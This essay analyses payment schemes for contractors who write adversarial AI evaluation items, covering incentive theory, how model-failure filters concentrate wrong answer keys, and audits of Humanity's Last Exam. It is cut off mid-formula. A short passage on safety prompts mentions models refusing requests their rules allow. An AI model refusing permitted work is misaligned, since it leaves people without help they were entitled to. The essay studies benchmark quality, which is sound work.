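# Incentive design for contractors who write adversarial evaluation data

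## What adversarial evaluation data is and why payment shapes it

Adversarial evaluation data consists of test questions and tasks that people write so that a current AI model gets them wrong. AI laboratories and the builders of benchmarks (the standard tests developers use to compare models) buy it because ordinary tests no longer separate better models from worse ones once every leading model scores near the top. Contractors write much of this data, and the terms on which buyers pay them strongly influence what the buyers get.

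An *item* is one question or task together with its *answer key*, the answer on record as correct, or with marking rules that replace the key. A *writer* produces items, and a *reviewer* answers or judges other people's items. The *target model* is the model, or panel of models, that must get an item wrong before the organiser accepts or rewards the item. A *model-failure filter* is a rule that lets an item through only when the target model gets it wrong. A *sound* item is clear and has a correct key, while a *flawed* one is ambiguous, unanswerable or wrongly keyed. Flawed items can also pass the filter, because the target model may be marked wrong for a sensible answer.

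Language researchers were collecting data this way by 2019. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a test of whether one sentence follows from another, asked its writers for examples that would fool the model "but that another person would correctly classify", and it needed a separate verification step to check that people could classify them. *Beat the AI* (2020) accepted only reading questions that the model answered wrongly, and collected 12,000 questions against each of three progressively stronger models. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), where crowdworkers asked questions about pictures, was less strict and let workers submit the job after fooling the model once or after ten failed tries.

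*A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (July 2026) describes a medical benchmark built in a typical modern way. A clinician writes a task and a rubric, a list of separate statements that an ideal response would satisfy, each weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). Three leading models attempt the task, which is kept only if their rubric scores average below 0.60. A second clinician checks that the rubric is medically defensible, sensibly weighted and complete. The three models also grade the responses, and if at least two of them disagree with the expert's grade on a statement, it goes back to the clinician for a final ruling. The five tasks in the finished set had average scores from 0.09 to 0.57, the highest just under the cutoff.

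### What the writers produce

Exam questions are the simplest items. Each is a short problem, usually at graduate level or above, with one checkable answer. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert questions, is a well-known example. *Xpertbench* (2026), which presents its own collection of professional tasks, argues that such exams mostly test recall or advanced retrieval and miss the open-ended problems that experts meet at work.

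Tasks with marking rules target those problems. The writer sets a piece of professional work, such as a memo or a spreadsheet, and writes the rubric for it. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a magazine feature that draws on interviews with more than 30 workers, reports that laboratories sometimes want rubrics only for requests their models can't yet handle, which workers call "stumpers". Finding them takes time because models fail in unexpected places. A model that can handle advanced physics may still tell a traveller to change between train lines that don't connect. The rubrics can also be long. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work, 71 experts helped build a pool of 1,051 candidate tasks with 32,274 criteria, about 31 per task.

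In an agent environment, the model has to act as well as answer. The writer or an engineering team builds a setting, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a company's files and email. Each task in it pairs an instruction with a grader that checks whether the model carried it out. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) has 50 such environments for tax work, with 1,789 files in total, and the best model passes 10.8% of the time. Dzieza describes projects at the data company Mercor in which one team spends several 16-hour days inventing a fictional firm's paperwork, and a second team then uses it to stump a model.

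Safety prompts test whether a model keeps to its own rules. A safety prompt is hard if the target model breaks those rules in its response, either by helping with something they forbid or by refusing something they allow. The answer key is a judgement about what the rules require in that case, since there is no fact to look up. An item is correct if its writer is right about both what the model should have done and whether its actual response fell short of that. If a writer submits a harmless request, the model helps, and the writer records a violation, the item is incorrect but still counts as a success in a tally of model failures.

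### Who employs them, and at what price

Some writers work directly for laboratories. Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, found that laboratories were building up their own data teams to avoid paying vendors' margins and to keep their training priorities confidential. Research groups recruit their own experts or use crowdwork sites. Much of the work goes through data companies, which Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) calls "labor middlemen". These companies find credentialed professionals and place them on laboratories' projects. One founder told Barber and Denain that the main thing they sell is that "they have the guys".

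Scale AI used to dominate this business. Its revenue exceeded $1.4 billion in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis, before Meta absorbed most of the company. It advertises more than 700,000 graduates. Mercor has grown fastest, according to public figures. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), its chief executive, Foody, puts its network at over five million experts and its valuation at $20 billion. Far fewer are at work at any one time. Mercor was paying contractors over $1.5 million a day in November 2025, according to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. By August 2026 it was paying more than $4 million a day, spread over 30,000 people, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

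That comes to roughly $133 per person per day. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily survey of platforms' job boards, showed a median of $90 an hour in early December 2026 for safety testing open to US residents, and the same for mathematics and science. A Mercor listing on AITraining.jobs offered $80 to $90 for designing and reviewing geophysics benchmarks. At the top end, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). In law, medicine and finance, the median was $300 at Surge AI but $24 at Volga Partners. At $90 an hour, $133 is the pay for about an hour and a half, so most contractors must be working short days or earning well below the advertised rates.

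Buyers also think in terms of price per task. Barber and Denain's interviewees said environment tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000, though the most complex software tasks can cost $20,000. Those prices mostly reflect demand for training data, since one interviewee guessed that requests for training tasks outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. But the same companies and many of the same people supply both.

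### What the buyer cannot see

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) to act on its behalf and can observe the result better than the conduct behind it. Buying evaluation data fits this description closely. The buyer receives a question, an answer key and a record of the target model failing. It doesn't see whether the writer worked the problem twice and looked for a second valid answer or just typed in the first plausible number, and the item may look the same either way.

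Barber and Denain heard this complaint from a researcher at one of the newer laboratories, who said that paying contractors is the easy part and asked, "How do you make sure they're actually verified?" Software that records hours can show that a writer sat at a keyboard for three hours, but not whether the writer worked carefully.

Each item has several qualities, and the buyer can measure some of them far more easily than others. This complicates paying for results, which is the textbook remedy when the only concern is whether contractors take care.

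### The multitask result

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines how pay affects work when an employer can measure only some of a worker's duties. One of its examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a teacher on a test bonus has reason to spend less effort on those and more on basic skills. Pay affects how people divide their attention among their duties as well as how hard they work, and the more strongly an employer rewards the duty it can measure, the less attention is left for the rest.

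Suppose a buyer pays $200 for every item that defeats the target model, and that finding one takes two hours and checking its answer key takes two more. In a 40-hour week, a careful writer delivers 10 items and earns $2,000, while a writer who skips the checks delivers 20 and earns $4,000. If 95% of the careful writer's items are sound and only half of the hasty writer's are, the buyer gets about ten sound items from either of them. But it pays the hasty writer twice as much and gets ten flawed items mixed in with the sound ones.

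Holmstrom and Milgrom's model makes the trade-off exact. Let effort 1 go into difficulty, which the buyer measures, and effort 2 into correctness, which it cannot measure at all. The buyer pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured difficulty. As long as the writer puts some effort into both, the best rate is

$$\alpha=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma^2\left(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

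Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what the buyer gains from a little more of each effort. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ measure how quickly each effort becomes more burdensome as the writer does more of it, and *C*₁₂ measures how much doing more of one adds to the burden of the other. The denominator includes the writer's aversion to risk, *r*, and the noise in the difficulty measure, σ².

Suppose *B*₁ = 100, *B*₂ = 150, *C*₁₁ = *C*₂₂ = 1 and *C*₁₂ = 0.6, and the test of difficulty is perfect, so σ² = 0. The best rate is 100 − 150 × 0.6 = 10, compared with 100 if the two efforts didn't compete (*C*₁₂ = 0). So the buyer should cut the reward for difficulty by nine tenths, even though the test measures difficulty without error. A better model test would not change that, because noise affects only the denominator of the formula.

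A starker version of the result, their Proposition 1, concerns a home-repair contractor whose punctuality the owner can measure and whose attention to detail the owner can't. It assumes that the job is worthless if the contractor ignores detail, and that the contractor finds an hour spent on either part equally burdensome. Any bonus for punctuality then leads the contractor to put all their effort into punctuality, and the owner gets nothing of value. The best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. Evaluation items come close to meeting the first assumption, because a question with a wrong answer key is worthless as a test however many models fail it.

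The fixed wage works in the model because people there will do a certain amount of work willingly and don't mind how they divide it, so they follow instructions. But a contractor with no interest in the job would do little of anything on a fixed wage. The sign of *C*₁₂ is also uncertain. Working through a problem in depth may help a writer both discover where models go wrong and get the answer key right, in which case *C*₁₂ is negative and rewarding difficulty also improves correctness. *Adversarial NLI* argues along these lines that its writers had better incentives to do a good job because they were trying to beat a model. But that project also verified its examples, so it can't show what the same writers would have done unchecked.

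In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, employers can use job design and restrictions as well as pay. An employer does better to group easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives, and the rest in another with weaker ones. Separating writers from reviewers fits this description fairly well. Holmstrom and Milgrom also treat restrictions as a substitute for incentives where performance is hard to measure. Data companies' monitoring software and bans on writing with AI fit that pattern.

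### Seconds against hours

A script can check within seconds whether an exam question defeats the target model by sending it the question and comparing the reply with the answer key. Agent tasks take longer to run but don't need anyone to watch them. Checking that a task is correct, however, requires a second expert. If no model ever solves a task, it may be impossible, and one founder told Barber and Denain that the way to rule this out is to have another person solve it blind. Surge AI puts each tax task through three layers of expert review. *OfficeTown* has reviewers check whether the inputs suffice, whether the question gives away the answer and whether the rubric allows for valid alternative solutions. Of its 406 final tasks, 12 still had only a model's review on record.

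The automatic check also tends to err by failing models wrongly, and a bonus for defeating the model pays for those false failures. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a study of coding benchmarks, three engineers examined 58 automatic verdicts on models' attempts and judged five of them wrong. All five were fails, on tasks whose descriptions left out details that the reference solution contained. The sample is small (30 tasks, with one engineer reviewing each).

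### Four properties to buy

An item is difficult if the target model fails on it, so difficulty is always relative to that model. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that the *Adversarial NLI* items were harder for every model tested, but it included too few target models to determine whether such items are unfair to the target model.

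Correctness means that the item is sound: clear, answerable and rightly keyed.

Relevance means that the model fails because it lacks the ability being tested. In one of Surge AI's tasks, a client asks whether to sell a condo in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date preserves a tax break, but a sale after August 2027 could lose it. One leading model never mentioned that deadline in five attempts, while another raised it every time. A tax adviser ought to raise it, so a model that omits it has failed at giving tax advice. If the model had failed because a scan was illegible, the item would have been just as hard but would have measured something other than tax advice.

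Variety means that the items don't all probe the same weakness. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that 29 benchmarks together covered 208 of 923 US occupations, including 29 of 36 in computing and mathematics but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. (Mercor sells evaluations, so it has an interest in finding gaps.) Items can cluster in the same way within a single project. A writer who is paid per item and has found one reliable weakness does best by submitting the same item fifty times with the names changed. Each of the fifty may be hard, correct and relevant, so if items are judged one at a time, the writer will be paid for all of them. Variety has to be judged across the whole set, because the value of the fiftieth item depends on the forty-nine already in it.

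## Why paying for model failure alone produces wrong answers

Suppose a buyer hires only careful writers, whose items are sound 95% of the time, and pays them for every item the target model fails. Even if nobody cheats or hurries, many of the items the buyer pays for will be flawed, because the model-failure filter removes most of the sound items and almost none of the flawed ones.

A contractor who writes a question with a correct answer key gets paid only if the question is too hard for the model, but one who writes a question with a wrong key gets paid even if it is easy, unless the model happens to give the same wrong answer.

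### How the filter concentrates errors

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the effect. Let *f* be the share of submissions that are flawed, *m* the share of flawed items that the model "fails", and *s* the share of sound items that it solves. Among the items that stump the model, the flawed share is

$$P(\text{flawed}\mid\text{model fails})=\frac{f\,m}{f\,m+(1-f)(1-s)}$$

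If 5% of submissions are flawed (*f*), the model fails on 97% of the flawed ones (*m*), and it answers 90% of the sound ones correctly (*s*), then 10,000 submissions include 500 flawed items, and the model fails on 485 of them. It also fails on 950 of the 9,500 sound items. Contractors therefore earn the fee on 1,435 items, of which 485, or about 34%, are flawed.

If the buyer switches to a stronger target model that solves 99% of sound items, the model still "fails" 485 flawed items but fails only 95 sound ones. The flawed share of failures rises to about 84%, even though the writers are exactly as careful as before.

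The obvious remedy is to have people review the items the model fails. Suppose reviewers remove 80% of the flawed items and keep 95% of the sound ones.

| Per 10,000 submissions | Model solves 90% of sound items | Model solves 99% of sound items |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed items that stump the model | 485 | 485 |
| Sound items that stump the model | 950 | 95 |
| Flawed share before review | 34% | 84% |
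| Flawed items left after review | 97 | 97 |
| Sound items left after review | about 903 | about 90 |
| Flawed share after review | 10% | 52% |

With the weaker model, the review leaves a set that most people would find acceptable, but with the stronger model, more than half the items left after the same review are bad.

The odds that a stumping item is flawed are *f*/(1 − *f*) multiplied by *m*/(1 − *s*). When the solve rate goes from 90% to 99%, 1 − *s* falls from 0.10 to 0.01 and the odds rise tenfold. The review multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.95, dividing them by a little under five. A second, equally good review with independent mistakes would lower the 52% only to 18%. To get back to 10% with a single review, the buyer would need one that catches 98% of flawed items.

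Paying for model failure alone works less well against a stronger model, because a smaller share of the items that stump it are sound. If the buyer pays $200 for each item that stumps the model and doesn't review the items, each sound item costs about $302 against the weaker model and $1,221 against the stronger one.

Harder questions are probably more prone to error, since a writer working at the edge of what they know will get more answers wrong. If writers respond to a stronger model with harder questions, the flawed share of the items that stump it will therefore probably rise above 34%, even if the solve rate comes back down to 90%. At that solve rate, if the flawed share of all submissions rises from 5% to 15%, 63% of the items that stump the model are flawed.

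### What payment adds

The derivation so far doesn't depend on pay, so the filter would have the same effect on items from volunteers or salaried staff. Payment matters because it can change *f*, the share of submitted items that are flawed.

In the example, a sound submission earns the fee 10% of the time against the weaker model, and a flawed one earns it 97% of the time. Against the stronger model, the sound submission earns it only 1% of the time. This gap can influence even honest writers. Someone whose question the model has just solved can look for a deeper problem, which may take days, or add a twist to the wording, which takes a minute. When the model's answer differs from the key, that is some evidence that the key is wrong, but the writer has a financial reason not to check. If the flawed share of submissions rises to 20%, flawed items make up 71% of the submissions the weaker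 model fails and 96% of those the stronger one fails.

### How the organisers collected Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, run by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is the best-documented case of a large project with this kind of filter. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 questions they ranked highest and $500 for each of the next 500, from a prize pool of $500,000 (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). Anyone with an accepted question could also be a co-author of the project's paper. Only 550 questions could win money, so most accepted writers were working for co-authorship or the chance of a prize.

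Before submitting a question, a writer had to test it on the leading models of the time, which were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two further versions of o1 if the question had no images. Every model had to fail if the question had a short exact answer, but one could succeed if it was multiple-choice, to allow for a lucky guess. The writer also supplied the answer key, a detailed rationale for the solution, and a name and affiliation.

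The same team's *Nature* paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), reports that when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the writer to change the question, for instance by altering the number of answer choices. This is sensible advice for removing lucky passes, but it also means that writers were revising their questions until the models failed.

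The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which human reviewers narrowed to 6,000 candidates. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the reviewers came from the company's Outlier platform and all had a graduate degree in their field. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help writers make their questions precise and closed-ended. In the second, organisers and expert reviewers approved the best questions, which produced a public set of 2,700 and a separate private set. The organisers then ran a bounty for error reports until 21 March 2025. They removed faulty questions and those easily answered by a web search, added some replacements from a backup pool, and ended up with 2,500.

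The scheme did not pay for model failure alone, since a question also had to satisfy reviewers. But Phan and colleagues report that reviewers did not have to verify the full accuracy of a rationale if doing so would take more than five minutes. The *Nature* version omits the five-minute figure and says only that reviewers "were not expected to verify the full accuracy" of each rationale. For a graduate-level question built to defeat every leading model, five minutes is rarely enough to do more than read the solution and see whether it looks plausible.

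The organisers had a practical reason for the limit. If a full check takes an expert two hours, checking 13,000 questions once takes 26,000 hours. At $90 an hour, a typical advertised rate for such work in late 2026, that costs $2.34 million, nearly five times the prize pool. On the same assumptions, checking only the 2,500 published questions would have cost about $450,000, roughly as much as the prizes, and so would have about doubled the project's budget for payments to people.

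### The rarest noble gas in 2002

FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab that builds AI agents to search scientific literature, began auditing the exam's biology and chemistry questions after noticing errors while testing its agents on them. One question it criticised asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter, and the answer listed in the key is oganesson.

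The noble gases form the last column of the periodic table. Helium, neon, argon, krypton, xenon and radon occur naturally, and radon is the scarcest of them, so a well-informed person would probably answer radon. The answer key relies on element 118, which sits below radon in the same column. Physicists first made it in 2002, which explains the odd choice of year.

The key's answer, oganesson, is hard to defend. Physicists have made only five atoms of it, and nobody has measured its properties. Calculations predict that it would be a solid, so it may not be a gas, and some chemists argue that it is too reactive to count as noble. Published figures for the Earth's noble gases, including some from 2002, leave it out. Its atoms also decay in about a thousandth of a second, so there was none on Earth for practically all of 2002, and calling it the rarest noble gas present that year is a stretch.

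A question like this easily passes both checks. Radon is the reasonable answer, but the filter records a failure when a model gives it. A reviewer can confirm in five minutes that oganesson belongs to the noble gas column and was first synthesized in 2002, so the rationale looks fine. The problem is in the words "gas", "noble" and "terrestrial", and finding it takes a chemist who is willing to do some background reading. All of the difficulty comes from the trick, because without it the question is trivia that any leading model could answer.

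Other bad keys look like honest mistakes. Another question is about how long a single-dose ampule stays usable after opening in a sterile environment. The key gives one hour and cites the US pharmacy standard. FutureHouse read the standard as allowing an hour only for vials, which would mean using an ampule immediately, and an independent expert agreed. FutureHouse suggested that the error might have come from a slide from a regulator's meeting, which is easy to misread as supporting the one-hour limit. A writer who made that mistake in good faith would have seen that the models' answers differed from the key and concluded that the question was hard.

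### What the audits found

In July 2025 FutureHouse reported that 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed evidence. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI-backed analysis and released a smaller vetted set. It blamed the errors on the incentive used to build the benchmark, arguing that requiring questions to defeat the models had led to "gotcha" questions that confused both writers and reviewers.

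The audit covers only two subjects, and the lab that ran it has some interest in finding wrong answer keys, because its agents lose marks to them. An answer that conflicts with a published paper also isn't necessarily wrong, because published papers are sometimes wrong.

The organisers had audited the questions themselves before release. They recruited students from top US universities to solve a sample of questions in full, and passed each suspected error between organisers, writers and auditors until they agreed. After the first round they removed or revised the kinds of questions that had caused trouble, then drew a second sample. (The *Nature* paper gives 200 questions per round; the preprint gives 300.) They finally estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set. In reply to FutureHouse, they organised a further review of a biology, chemistry and health subset and found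 disagreement on about 18%. The figure rose to 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to count against a question.

Much of the gap between 18% and 29% therefore comes from the rule for counting an error. The organisers defend the stricter rule in the *Nature* paper. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer and that the others had missed. Some questions draw on a contributor's own experiments, which a literature search won't find. And some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, whereas outside reviewers had looked for a source that proved the answer.

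That last defence might cover a question FutureHouse criticised about what adult snakeflies eat. FutureHouse could find no good evidence for the keyed answer, nectar, but most of the other options name species from New Zealand, where there are no snakeflies, so nectar may be the best option. Even so, a buyer should be wary of a rule that lets the writer defend the answer. The writer has co-authorship and perhaps a prize at stake, and has usually spent more time on the question than anyone else in the discussion. A question is also a poor test if several experts can't confirm its answer without the writer's help, even if the answer is right.

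Nobody audited the 70,000 attempts, but the 15.4% allows a rough estimate of their error rate. If the review removed sound and flawed questions at the same rate, about 2,000 of the 13,000 questions that went to review would have been flawed. With *m* at 97%, an error rate of just 3% among the attempts would produce that many. If the review instead cut the odds of a flaw as much as the review in the table did, about 9% of the attempts would have been flawed. These estimates are loose because some attempts were probably redrafts of the same question, but neither implies that the writers were dishonest or even unusually careless.

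### HLE-Verified

The most thorough check is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, February 2026), in which researchers at Alibaba and its Qwen model team reviewed all 2,500 questions. First, outside experts judged the question, the answer and the rationale separately. Several leading models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts then weighed the evidence. A question passed only if there was positive reason to think that both it and its answer were correct, and 668 passed as released.

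Two expert teams then independently proposed corrections that kept what the question was meant to test, and in-house experts chose between the proposals or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain because settling them would have required expertise the team lacked, outside references or resolving a dispute between experts.

The 73% figure overstates how much of the exam was wrong. Some of the 1,143 repaired items needed a change only to the rationale, which doesn't affect scores. The uncertain group includes subjects such as engineering and the humanities, where the checkers mostly couldn't tell whether the answers were valid. They usually could tell in mathematics and in biology and medicine. Among the items that did not pass the first stage, they judged 37% of the answers invalid in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine. Most of the answer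 errors they repaired were wrong answers rather than vague or incomplete ones.

One of these questions was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft words that the first accepts or rejects. The question was what share of the drafts to expect the model to accept if the same model does both jobs. The answer is exactly 1 by the definition of the algorithm. The answer key had less than 1, on the grounds that graphics chips can produce slightly different numbers for the same calculation. Models that knew the theory were therefore marked as failing an easy question.

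Correcting the exam raised models' scores by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. GPT-5.2 went from 33.4% to 43.3% on the text-only questions, and from 14.4% to 52.5% on the questions whose wording or key had changed. If scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same, dividing the overall gain (9.95 points) by the gain on the changed questions (38.04 points) gives the share of questions that changed, about 26%. Across the seven models in the results, this calculation gives about 26% for five, and 24% and 29% for the other two. Some changes only fixed notation, so 26% is not the share of questions with wrong keys. But it is in the same range as FutureHouse's estimate and covers many more subjects.

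The results also show that the worked example's conclusion hardly depends on the 97% figure. On the changed questions as first released, the seven models scored between 8% and 20%, so they "failed" between 80% and 92% of them. Replacing 97% with 80% in the formula lowers the flawed shares only from 34% to 30% and from 84% to 81%.

Wrong answer keys also distorted the exam's measure of overconfidence. Models state how confident they are in each answer, and the organisers took the large gap between confidence and accuracy as a sign that models don't recognise the limits of their knowledge. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures that gap, fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. Part of its apparent overconfidence came from high confidence in correct answers that had been marked wrong.

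One weakness of the design is that Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find suspect questions and suggest repairs. A question that strong models all miss could get another expert check, while a wrong answer key that the models happen to share is easier to overlook. Corrections found this way tend to raise scores, which may account for some of the 7 to 10 points. Experts made the final decisions, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

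### Filter, pay or review

These audits cannot show that the payment rule caused the errors, because nobody built a version of the exam under another rule. Even if every writer had been on a salary, the filter would have concentrated mistakes, a five-minute review would have let many of them through, and questions from the edge of research would have been hard to key correctly. The organisers' first audit did find that writers with low acceptance rates were a common source of imprecise questions, but it did not establish whether those writers were chasing prizes or were less expert.

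An experiment could separate these causes by randomly assigning writers from one pool to two contracts, one that pays for defeating the model and one that also requires a second expert to reach the same answer unaided. Experts who didn't know which contract a question came from would then solve a sample from each group, including questions the model had solved. The flaw rate across all submissions would show how the contract affects writers' behaviour, and the rate among questions the model failed would show what the filter adds. If the filter causes most of the flaws, the buyer would gain more from spending on checking than from changing how writers are paid.

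### When the model gets better

The leading models scored below 10% when the exam came out. By October 2026, LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* listed a top score of 70.0% with access to tools, from Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, and its *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had Claude Fable 5 in first place in August with 55.5%.

The selection effect also distorts how scores are read. Suppose that 15.4% of the keys are wrong and that a model misses all of those questions. Wrong keys would then account for about a sixth of the failures of a model that scores 8%, and about half the failures of one that scores 70%. Anyone who studies the best model's remaining failures to learn what it can't do will largely be looking at the exam's mistakes. The organisers foresaw such a "noise ceiling" and planned an updated version, HLE-Rolling, for when models began to reach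 it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam among its legacy evaluations and includes a set called HLE-Diamond in its main index.

Prizes for defeating models are still in use. On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 everyday prompts, along with a three-week public contest that offers $50,000 for tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that are easy to explain and solve, so that a failure is surprising. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

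The five best models get 96% to 98% of these prompts right on a single try, so a filter that keeps only the entries a model gets wrong can keep mostly flawed ones. If models solve 97% of the sound tasks that entrants write, and 5% of all entries are flawed, then 63% of the entries a model gets wrong will be flawed. But a reviewer can count mugs in a few seconds, so a review could realistically catch 98% of flawed entries. If it also keeps 95% of the sound ones, the flawed share of the remaining entries falls to about 3%.

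## Choosing between hourly pay, payment per item, bonuses and prizes

The form of pay determines who bears the cost of work on items that fail review. Suppose a writer spends four hours on a question and a reviewer rejects it because it has a second valid answer. Under an hourly wage, the buyer still pays for those four hours, whereas under payment per accepted item, the writer earns nothing for them. The form of pay also affects who applies for the work.

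### Five forms of pay

Writers paid by the hour lose no pay when an item is rejected, so a writer who starts to doubt an answer key can say so and drop the question. But the buyer pays as much for an idle hour as for a careful one, and has to rely on supervision, or on the writer's wish to be hired again, to keep up the quality of the work. Hourly pay suits people who need a predictable income and experts whose time is too valuable to risk going unpaid if a reviewer rejects their items. It also suits people who doubt that their items would pass review.

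Payment per accepted item rewards whatever the acceptance test measures, and the writer bears the risk of rejection. Suppose an item takes four hours, half of all submissions pass, and the buyer pays $720 for each one that does, for an average of $90 an hour. A writer of average skill who submits ten items in a 40-hour week would earn $3,600 on average, but has about a 17% chance of getting three or fewer accepted and earning at most $2,160. People who expect to beat the average have good reason to apply for such work, and so do people who have found a quick way to get past the review.

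With a conditional bonus, the buyer usually pays a base amount for each item or batch, plus a bonus for each item that passes stated tests. If an item fails, the buyer has still paid the base and the writer gets no bonus, so they share the risk in whatever proportion the buyer chooses. The base attracts people who wouldn't work without guaranteed pay, and the bonus gives the better writers a reason to stay.

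Prizes pay the top-ranked contributors and leave everyone else unpaid. The prize pool of Humanity's Last Exam was about $38 for each of the roughly 13,000 questions that stumped the models, or enough for 26 minutes of work at $90 an hour. Contests like this attract people who are confident of winning, enjoy the challenge or want something else from the project.

Co-authorship costs the buyer almost nothing. It appeals mostly to academics and students. A practising lawyer, for example, gains little from being listed on a machine-learning paper. If one accepted item is enough to earn co-authorship, the offer gives contributors no reason to write a second. A sense of contributing to science also doesn't reliably make people more accurate. *Making Better Use of the Crowd*, a tutorial on research with crowdworkers, describes an experiment by Chandler and Kapelner in which people labelled medical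 images. Those who knew that the labels would help medical researchers labelled more images, but their work was not significantly better. Those who expected the researchers to throw the labels away did worse work.

### Experiments with crowdworkers

Most experimental evidence on pay comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small sums. Most of it concerns labelling or similar work, where the worker judges, sorts or copies existing material.

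In a 2009 study, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts paid people at different rates to put jumbled traffic-camera pictures back in order. People on higher rates did more of the work but were no more accurate. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, argue that this is unsurprising because Mason and Watts paid a fixed amount per task regardless of quality, so a worker did best by doing the minimum and moving on. On their reading, the experiment shows a problem with flat rates per item but leaves open whether paying for quality would improve the work. However, a Penn Gazette report of a talk by Watts mentions a bonus for accuracy, which also had no measurable effect. Robertson and Yoon, in *You Get What You Pay For*, found that both the level and the structure of pay substantially affected the effort and attention of Mechanical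 Turk workers.

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) examines when paying for quality works. In the first experiment, 1,000 people proofread an article containing 20 planted typing errors for a base payment of $0.50. One group could earn another $1 by finding 75% of the errors that other workers found, a second group got the extra $1 unconditionally, and a third got nothing extra. People in the first two groups found about 1.3 more errors on average than those in the third. Total pay averaged $0.97 per worker with the conditional bonus, compared with $1.50 with the unconditional one.

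Oddly, the unconditional dollar helped. The researchers think this is because Mechanical Turk workers always feel they are on performance pay, since a client can reject their work, and a rejection also lowers the approval rating that other clients look at. To test this, they told half of the people in each group that finding a single error would guarantee the $0.50 base payment. Among people with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer errors, but the guarantee made no significant difference among people with the conditional bonus. So a buyer who offers a conditional bonus can probably guarantee the base payment without losing quality. *Making Better Use of the Crowd* recommends rejecting work only in extreme cases, because a rejection can keep a well-meaning worker from getting future jobs.

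The size of the bonus mattered more than its exact threshold. Requiring workers to find 25% of the errors that others found worked about as well as requiring 75%, although the result for 25% was statistically weaker. Requiring 100% produced no clear gain, perhaps because some people gave up. Offering a bonus of five cents on top of the $0.50 had no effect, but across the range tested, each extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more errors found.

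Yin and colleagues found no effect of size among bonuses of 4, 8, 16 and 32 cents, but all were at least four times the one-cent base pay, so even the smallest may have been enough to get workers' attention. Changing the bonus between tasks did affect performance. Workers did two tasks in a row, and in one version each task was to spot five differences between two pictures. When the bonus dropped from 32 cents to 4 for the second task, workers' scores fell by about 0.8 of a difference more than the scores of those who stayed on 32 cents. A buyer who starts a project with a generous bonus to attract writers and then cuts it may get worse work than one who paid the lower bonus throughout.

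A bonus also can't improve work that doesn't depend on effort. Ho and colleagues repeated their test with three other tasks. The bonus helped people spot differences between images, but it did not help them transcribe handwriting or recordings of heavily accented speech. People without a bonus already got 95.2% of the handwritten words right, which left little room for improvement. They got only 75.4% right with the recordings, but people who spent longer did no better. In proofreading, by contrast, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more errors found.

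The researchers suggest running a pilot at a flat rate and checking whether people who take longer do better work. The pilot is worthwhile because, according to the team's own tutorial on the experiments, they often guessed wrong about which tasks would respond to effort. For evaluation items, the buyer could check whether the time a writer spends on an item predicts whether it survives an expert's review. A correlation wouldn't prove that time improves items, since slower writers might simply be better ones. But if there is no correlation, the buyer would probably do better to spend the money on hiring.

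### Double or nothing

Someone labelling data for a fixed fee has no reason to admit being unsure. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou designed a payment rule to change that. Each batch includes some check questions, whose answers the organiser already knows, and the worker can skip any question. With three checks and a maximum payment of 80 cents, the reward starts at 10 cents and doubles for each check the worker gets right. A wrong answer on any check reduces it to zero.

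In general, let *T* be the confidence above which the organiser wants an answer, *μ* the maximum payment, *G* the number of checks and *C* the number the worker gets right. The payment is

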